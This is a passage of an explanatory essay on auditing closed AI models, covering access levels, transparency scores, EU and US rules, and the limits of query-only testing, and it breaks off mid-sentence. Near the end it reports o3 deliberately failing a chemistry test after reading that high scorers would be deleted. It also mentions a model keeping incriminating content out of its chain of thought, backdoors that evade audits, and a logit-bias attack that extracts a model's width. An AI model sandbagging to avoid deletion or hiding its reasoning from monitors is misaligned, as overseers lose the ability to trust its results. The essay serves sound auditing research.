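# Auditing AI Systems Whose Architecture Only the Developer Knows

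## What an outsider can be shown and what the developer keeps back

AI auditing is the examination of an AI system, and often of the company behind it, by people who do not work for that company. The hardest systems to audit at present are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build the most capable models, keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers send and receive text but never get a copy of the program. The companies publish test results and safety reports but little about how the models work inside. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that the companies are becoming more restrictive about data and architecture to protect a competitive advantage.

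Regulators, customers and independent researchers still want to check the companies' claims. How much they can check depends on what they can see, and the terms for describing that access are easiest to learn on a model whose design is public.

### One question, followed through a model

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta built them. Suppose someone asks the smallest model in the paper, which has about eight billion parameters, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

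Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. Each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 32 layers, one after another, and every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the end of the question can take in something from the position of "Dallas". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and has 14,336 units called neurons. Neither part overwrites the list; each adds to it. After layer *i* the list at a given position is

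r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the contribution of attention and m(i) that of the MLP. After the last layer the model turns the list at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Exponentiating them and dividing each by the total gives probabilities. Software then picks a token (with luck, "Austin"), appends it to the text and runs the whole procedure again for the next one. This design is the transformer.

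The architecture is the part of that description that would stay the same for a different question or after different training: the 32 layers, their widths, their order, and which outputs are added together. The weights are the roughly eight billion numbers that training sets. Activations are the intermediate numbers for this one question, including 458,752 neuron values at every position (32 layers of 14,336 neurons). Chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. If the user asks for reasoning first, the model may write "Dallas is in Texas", which anyone can read and which becomes input to the next pass. If the model answers "Austin" straight away, any intermediate step involving Texas has to happen inside the layers.

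The architecture doesn't determine whether the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". Training might equally have produced a direct shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" in the same 32 layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate step in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the five highest logits and kept the 257 above a threshold of half a percent. From these they picked by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then turned groups up or down and observed how the answer changed. With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still produced state capitals, but those of other states.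 Such interventions changed the top answer for five of the six groups, all but the "state" group.

That is good evidence for a Texas step, but it leaves 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained for one easy question. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Even a developer with full access to a model can struggle to explain how it reaches an answer. Anthropic has the architecture, weights and training records of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yet to study how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had to build a second, more readable model with 30 million components to approximate the first. They found that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a shortcut that skipped it. When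 they swapped the Texas components for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the model's computation. Tools have since improved, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an automated pipeline that recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step capital questions. Still, these are among the most studied questions in the field, and success on them does not show that the pipeline would explain a long piece of reasoning about, say, a cyberattack.

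### Three kinds of missing knowledge

An outsider may not know something about a model because it is not well understood or because the developer has not shared it. Vadlamani and colleagues combine these reasons when they write that system internals and development decisions "are not well understood (or even shared)", but each needs a different remedy.

The developer withholds some facts it knows, such as the number of layers in a closed model, which somebody at the company could state in a sentence. The obstacle is a lack of permission, which a law, a contract or a change of mind by the developer would remove.

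Other facts have never been properly written down. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers often arrive at their training settings through weeks or months of testing. The chosen settings remain in the code, but a few engineers, some of whom have left, may be the only people who remember why the alternatives were rejected. An auditor can't get these reasons by demanding documents that don't exist. The auditor has to interview people, or a regulator has to require, before the work starts, that developers record their reasons.

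An outsider also cannot be shown what the developer does not understand, such as how a model gets from most questions to most answers. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* states that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The law cannot make a developer disclose an explanation that does not exist, and only research will supply one.

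When a regulator asks why a model behaved badly, the company may answer "we don't know." That may be true, or the company may be hiding something it knows, and the two cases look alike from outside.

### Auditing and understanding

Auditing, in the narrow sense, means checking a stated claim against evidence, which is different from understanding a model well enough to explain its behaviour and predict it in cases nobody has tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation. A full audit, as the paper describes it, includes both and also covers the company's security and decision-making.

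Independent verification and an understanding of how a model works can each exist without the other. An auditor with the weights file can confirm a claim that the model has 32 layers by counting them, but this won't show how the model answers a question about Dallas. The Anthropic researchers learned a good deal about how their model does that, but they were studying their employer's product, so their work is not an independent check.

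To check a claim that a model will never do something, an auditor needs some understanding of how the model works. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to flatter a user's politics. An auditor who can only ask it questions can collect any number of conversations without flattery, but the model might still flatter users in other conversations. With access to the model's activations, an auditor can test whether they contain information about the user's politics. If classifiers cannot recover any, that is much stronger evidence against flattery, because the model would need this information to tailor its answers. However, a better classifier might still find it.

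### Kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This lets the auditor test whether the model names the right capital for all fifty states, which no published description of the model can establish. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or selected activations. With token probabilities, the auditor can see exactly how likely the model was to name Houston as the capital of Texas. With outputs alone, the auditor would need about a million tries to see an answer that comes up once in a million.

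White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights, activations and architecture, and intervene in the model's computation. Testing whether the model's answer "Austin" depends on an intermediate "Texas" step requires this access, because the auditor has to change the Texas neurons and run the model again. Outside-the-box information covers code, training data, documentation, logs, internal test results and interviews with staff. An auditor who wants to know whether the developer noticed a certain failure before release, and what it did about it, needs this information because the weights don't contain it.

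Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum, but credits it with working on any architecture and showing what the system does in practice. Authors also differ in how they classify access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own examples) as a white-box technique, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list it as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore learn little about the auditor's access from the label alone.

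The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves the details open. Charnock and colleagues try to fill in those details with three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which specifies model access, information and time separately. They match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods.

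| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries; versions from different stages of training; a version without refusal training; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training data; system prompt; the developer's assertions about its internal tests; safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
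| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on custom data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | All of AL1, plus tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any chosen objective, full access to the safety filters | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and how staff curated it, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

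Having more of what one column lists does not make up for having less of what another lists. The authors argue that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) stays very hard to find by questioning the model, even for an evaluator who holds the full training data. Internal reports are little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them, and the authors note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AL3, they found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

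The table's information lists include the architecture of safety filters and of the software around a model, but not the architecture of the model itself at any access level. An evaluator with full activations could read off the number of layers and their widths, but one at AL1 or AL2 would not be entitled to a description of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues count such details among the secrets that grey-box access might leak.

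### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for withholding a model's weights. The weights are a file, and whoever copies it has the product without paying to train it. They can also remove its safeguards, since Casper and colleagues report that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and each additional person or machine with access increases the risk of a leak.

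Trade secrets can leak even when no file is copied. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it returned, and they worry that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Architecture is unusually exposed because a good design idea may fit in one sentence, and even an honest evaluator will remember it, whereas a weights file is enormous and transferring it leaves traces.

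Users also have an interest in what auditors see. Records of real conversations are some of the best evidence of how a system behaves in use, but giving them to an auditor reveals the company's secrets as well as things users typed in the belief that no stranger would read them.

Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny but accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. Criminals and states already misuse AI systems, and an exact account of how a safeguard works would also show them how to break it. Developers already withhold details of their analyses of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason.

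Theft of weights and the privacy of users are reasons to guard weights and logs, but not to withhold how many layers a model has or how often they run. The main argument for keeping the architecture secret is that it is a trade secret. Misuse is a lesser one, since a published design might help others build a similar model with no safeguards. All four reasons are stronger against publishing something than against showing it to one auditor under a duty of confidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers on such terms. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees, whom rival laboratories regularly try to hire, may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors.

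### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that a trained model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. Shevlane calls this controlled interaction "structured access". It includes rules on who may use the system and for what, and barriers against altering or reproducing it. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface.

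Shevlane thought that selective publication could not achieve the same thing. Published information spreads easily and cannot be taken back. With a dual-use technology, there is also no convenient level of disclosure that allows the good uses but prevents the bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not generate any text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot.

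He was thinking mainly of ordinary users, but he saw that structured access could also serve auditors. An outside researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Later proposals for secure inspection build on arrangements like this. He also addressed the objection that structured access lets the developer control who learns what. He replied that open release lets more people use a technology freely but gives the public no say over how others use it, and that governments could set the terms of access and require developers to allow some minimum of outside study. Where no government has done so, the developer decides what an auditor sees.

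## What is written down about a closed model, and who may demand it

The most systematic evidence of how little companies publish about the design of closed models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, on which companies build other products.)

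*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

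The final average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare because the researchers changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were harder to meet. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) in 2024 but not in 2025. Still, the Index is much better evidence of how little companies disclosed in 2025 than of how fast they were becoming more secretive.

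It also measures only disclosure. A company earns a point by publishing an answer, and the researchers do not inspect the model to check whether the answer is right.

### What the Index found about architecture

Two of the 100 questions ask about architecture directly. For the easier one, a company has to disclose the model's kinds of input and output, its components, its number of parameters (weights) and its general design. The company can round the parameter count to one significant figure, and its description of the design can be incomplete as long as it is clear. The sample answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the score sheet for o3, takes a few lines to describe an imaginary transformer with 70 billion parameters. For the harder question, the company has to give enough detail for an outsider to build the same design, which it could do by publishing a configuration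 file.

Five of the 13 companies passed the harder question. The category scores imply that they were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, the same five that let anyone download their weights. Companies that release their weights have little choice but to describe the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how to arrange them. No company that kept its weights private described its architecture in that much detail.

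Writer, which sells models to businesses, was the only company with private weights to pass even the easier question. It disclosed the size and general design of its Palmyra X5, so a company can publish these facts and still have a product to sell. But Writer put the cost of building the model at about 7 to 8 million dollars, and a company that has spent far more may feel it has more to protect.

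The table shows the share of questions that each of eight developers satisfied in four of the Index's categories. "Model information" contains the two architecture questions, one on which earlier models the model derives from, and one on the time and computation it needs to run. "Safeguards" covers protections that the developer trained into the model and whether the developer published tests of them.

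| Developer and model | Weights | Model information | Training compute | Properties of training data | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Private | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Private | 25% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Private | 0% | 11% | 0% | 40% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Private | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Private | 75% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
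| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

OpenAI and Anthropic match IBM on safeguards but disclose almost nothing about design, while Meta and DeepSeek do the reverse. An auditor who wants to know how a company handles risk would rank these developers differently from one who wants to know what it built, but the overall score doesn't show this. Amazon, Midjourney and Mistral also scored zero on model information.

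A company can score zero on a question even if it disclosed part of the answer. The easier architecture question gives no partial credit. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic objected that it had published most of the information apart from the parameters and architecture, and that it should either receive the point or see the question split into parts. The researchers accepted that Anthropic had disclosed the kinds of input and output but still gave no point. This partial disclosure makes little difference to an auditor of architecture, because it omits the parameters and the architecture itself.

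Anthropic's replies also help distinguish information that a developer withholds from information that may never have been fully written down. When asked about architecture and training compute, the company called the information proprietary and cited its competitive advantage, so it plainly has these facts. When asked about the objectives of each training stage, it replied that every stage has numerous objectives and that it does not list them exhaustively. A full list may not exist, so access to Anthropic's files might not provide one.

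IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues note that the models with the highest outside estimates of compute come from the developers that disclose the least. OpenAI stated that o3 was trained on "diverse datasets", including public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The researchers gave no point for this because the collection methods remained unclear. No company in the Index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so an outsider can't tell from the documents whether a high score reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions.

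### How the architecture left OpenAI's documents

OpenAI used to publish its designs. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and its 96 layers. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token, but gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", or about how it had assembled the data and trained the model. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

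In the same passage, OpenAI committed to independent auditing. It planned to show further technical details to more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. So in 2023 OpenAI already distinguished between telling the public and telling outsiders it chose itself.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the GPT series, describes the documentation for later models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Wan and colleagues found that such documents generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

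OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026) on 3 September with what was then its most capable widely released model. The card's "Model Data and Training" section states that Astra learned from diverse datasets, that OpenAI filtered the data, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught the model to reason before it answers. The section does not give the architecture, parameter count or amount of compute. It also omits the kind of short list of data sources that OpenAI provided for o3, which received no point in the Index for that list.

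The rest of the card is informative. For instance, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Many such techniques require activations or weights, which a system card can't supply.

Auditors should treat a system card as a company attestation and note the date of the copy they used. In the four weeks after release, OpenAI revised its card's explanation of the alignment tests, corrected health-test results that a misconfiguration had distorted, and added two appendices. A feature's absence from a card also doesn't show that the model lacks it. If a developer customarily leaves out architecture, its cards for an ordinary transformer and for something quite new could read the same. This matters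 more as designs diverge. Wan and colleagues added their question about detailed architecture partly because models have moved away from the standard transformer, so the name of the general type now conveys less.

### What European officials can ask for

Some regulators have the legal power to make a company disclose a model's design. The strongest such powers over general-purpose models are in the European Union's AI Act (2024). Article 53 requires a company that places such a model on the EU market to keep technical documentation and to give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

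Annex XI requires the documentation to include the architecture and number of parameters, the computing resources used for training, and information about the data. It must also explain the main design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made", so developers have to record reasoning that might otherwise be lost when their engineers leave.

Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products are also entitled, under Annex XII of the EU AI Act, to documentation that covers its architecture and number of parameters, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public has no such right. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not a description of the model's design.

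"Architecture" in the annexes could mean anything from the single word "transformer" to a file from which someone could rebuild the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, includes a documentation form. The form has a field for a general description of the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. An official who receives only that knows little more than a reader of the GPT-4 report. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models, which may pose systemic risks, are to keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office.

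Under Article 91, the Commission may request a model's documentation and any additional information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access for this evaluation through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry it out. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

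Source code would normally show a model's architecture, since it has to specify the layers and the connections between them, but it would not reveal the weights learned in training. Article 92 doesn't name weights or activations. Its reference to other technical means might cover them, but a company could dispute that, and the article leaves the detailed arrangements to later rules. An expert who wanted to test whether a model uses an intermediate "Texas" step would need the reference to be read broadly enough to include them.

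| Material | What it tells the reader about design | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Nothing about architecture | Everyone |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | General architecture and number of parameters | Those companies |
| Technical documentation | Architecture, number of parameters, design choices and reasons, compute | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
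| Access for an official evaluation | Whatever the interface, source code or other tools show | The Commission and experts it appoints |

Officials and experts must keep most of what they learn this way confidential. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only what they strictly need, and to keep the material secure. An expert could read the code, find that a published claim about the architecture was false, and report this to the Commission, but could not freely publish the design. This meets the trade-secret objection to disclosure, but everyone else has to trust the Commission's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

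The documentation duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers the flagship models in the 2025 Index, which all date from May 2025 or earlier. A model that first reached the EU market in September 2026 does not get the extra time.

Private auditors have none of these powers. The code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to have qualified independent evaluators test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, signatories are to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could use this access to measure much more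 of the model's behaviour than customers can, including what it can do without its refusals, but it gives them no right to ask about architectural details such as the number of layers.

### California, New York and the White House

California and New York have relied on publication and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the results of risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by reporting that. The law does not require developers to describe the architecture or give auditors a right to see a description.

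SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for a redaction allows, describe its nature and justify it, so an auditor can at least learn that something is missing. The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful for facts that were never written down, because they cover employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

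Two other California proposals dealt with auditing more directly. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. Such a body could have refused to certify a model it was not allowed to inspect, but a developer could have avoided inspection by going without a certificate. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. It addressed who may call themselves an auditor but did not specify what a developer has to show them.

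New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Neither law gives private auditors a right to inspect a design. A judge may order a company to produce source code in a lawsuit, as judges have done with some older closed systems, but only if somebody has a case to bring.

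At the end of September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose steps are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), so a company could keep its pledge by hiring an evaluator who never sees the architecture.

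Suppose a developer claims its newest model has the same design as the previous one. In Europe, the AI Office could request the documentation for both models and, if that was too vague, ask for the source code. A private auditor in California or New York could look for a contradiction in the published reports, but these need not describe the design. Under the Accord, the auditor could ask the developer, and the answer would depend on their contract.

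### Who controls the report

Those contracts also affect what an auditor may publish after seeing confidential material. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

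The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said it redacts confidential information as standard practice. Both unnamed people said the companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person familiar with the matter.

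The evidence about existing contracts is firmer because Reuters saw one. That contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, and the companies' concern is serious. People who spoke to Reuters described worries that evaluators working inside a developer, under the embedded arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could take secrets to a rival.

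The facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones that matter for judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Details of a model's architecture could easily fall into both categories. If a design change lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator would want to explain that to readers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, but the developer could reasonably call that information a trade secret.

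More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. OpenAI says it lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, which would meet a narrower need. Without that disclosure, a reader who finds no mention of architecture in an audit report cannot tell whether the auditor never asked about it, asked and got nothing, or saw the design and had to leave it out.

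## What queries alone can establish

Anyone with an account can send a closed model thousands of questions and study the answers, even without legal powers or a contract with the developer. The developer doesn't review the findings first. Better tools may let outsiders learn more this way, but some limits are mathematical and would remain no matter how many questions they asked.

### Different machines, same answers

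Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved one such limit in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined an experimenter who can press the buttons of a sealed device and watch its lamps but can't open it. The device has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines which lamps are lit, and each press moves it to another state. Moore showed that for any device and any finite experiment on it, there are other devices that would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart.

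Queries alone cannot establish that a system of unknown design will never produce a given behavior. Suppose an experimenter presses the only button on a box 100 times and the box's lamp stays dark. The lamp may not be wired, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 101. If the lamp stays dark on the next press, that rules out this counter but not one set to 102.

A single fact about the box's design can turn a run of observations into a proof. For example, an experimenter might know that the box has at most 50 states. Within 50 presses, it must then return to a state it has already been in, and from there it can only repeat itself. If the lamp has stayed dark for all 50 presses, it will stay dark forever.

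A language model running on a computer is a finite machine, but it has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, there are about 10^51 possible prompts of just ten tokens. A model could have a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase, which an auditor who doesn't know it is unlikely ever to type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can escape even an auditor who inspects the weights.

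Moore's devices differ somewhere, so a lucky experimenter might find the difference, but two designs can also agree on every possible input. Suppose one developer builds a block of 16 layers and runs it twice for every token. If F is the function the block applies to a list of numbers r, the model computes F(F(r)). Another developer builds an ordinary stack of 32 layers and gives layers 17 to 32 exact copies of the weights in layers 1 to 16. The lower half computes F(r) and the upper half applies F again, so this model also computes F(F(r)). Both models produce the same logits for every possible prompt.

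The architectures still differ. The looped model has half as many layer weights, and its developer can change how often the block runs without adding weights. An auditor with the weights files would probably notice quickly, since one file would contain 16 layers and the other 32. Nobody can detect the difference from the answers, so an auditor could not determine from transcripts alone whether GPT-6 Astra runs any of its layers more than once.

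Response times don't help much in telling the two models apart, because both do the same arithmetic for each token. They might help if a model looped more often on hard questions, since tokens there would take longer. But times also vary with server load, and an ordinary stack that skipped some layers on easy tokens would show the same pattern.

For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need to know whether a model is looped. Both models in the example run 32 layers in a row before producing each token, so they have the same room for reasoning that nobody can read. Answers don't reveal the exact number of layers either. Because each layer only adds to the list it receives, a developer could append ten layers that add zero without changing the model's answers.

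### What a clean record is worth

Most auditors care more about how a model behaves than about how many layers it has, and behaviour is something they can count. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. (A handy approximation for n clean tests is 3/n.) If the true rate were any higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20.

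For a product with ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. That matters little if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent, the auditor would want to rule out even one a day, which would take about 30 million clean tests.

Even the 0.1% depends on assumptions that the auditor can't check from the answers. The tests have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question give the auditor less information than 3,000 unrelated questions. Users also have to get the model the auditor tested, but the developer may have updated it since or given the auditor a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise prompts from well-known tests, send those to the advertised model and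 answer everyone else with a cheaper one. A developer could also pass off the response to one input as the response to another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that this is easier to catch with access to a model's internals.

The limit applies only to inputs like those the auditor sampled, and users may send different ones. If 1% of those ten million daily uses were long programming sessions, and the model failed in 2% of them, there would be 2,000 failures a day that an auditor who tested only short questions would never see. Some users also search for failures on purpose, so their inputs are nothing like a random sample.

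The assumption that a model doesn't react to being tested has weakened the most in recent years, because language models can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

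Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's answers, so these figures don't mean that 80% of the results were worthless, but it sometimes does. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's model o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted answers that earned a failing score. An auditor who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that the model was bad at chemistry.

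If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even 30 million recognisable tests would establish a precise limit only on how often it fails during testing, not on how often it fails in ordinary use.

### How token probabilities gave away a model's width

Some interfaces return numbers along with the text, and for a while outsiders could use those numbers to measure part of the architecture. This counts as grey-box access under the definitions used here, although any paying customer had it.

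The measurement relies on the last step of a language model, which multiplies a final list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the final list is the model's hidden dimension, or width (4,096 in the smallest Llama 3 model). The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the logits can't all vary freely.

The table describes a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. The second column shows the weights for each token. Three prompts produce the internal lists (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 3), and the other columns show the resulting logits. For example, the logit for "Houston" on prompt A is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4.

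| Token | Weights | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Houston | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Dallas | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sacramento | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Texas | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of logits, and column C is the sum of columns A and B. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of A and B, because two internal numbers can't generate more than two independent patterns. The outsider therefore collects columns until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent columns is the model's width. Geometrically, the logits lie in a space with no more dimensions than the model's hidden state.

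In a real model, rounding errors mean that no column is ever an exact sum of the others, so researchers compute the singular values of the whole table. These measure how much each independent direction contributes, and researchers look for the point where they suddenly drop to almost nothing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) tried this on six open models and measured the width to within one dimension on five of them. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 when the width is 768. The researchers traced this to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

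No commercial interface returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's showed the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) of only the five likeliest tokens. But it also let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens, which is useful for blocking unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues used the two features together. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside R, the token that the model had favoured anyway. For each boosted token i,

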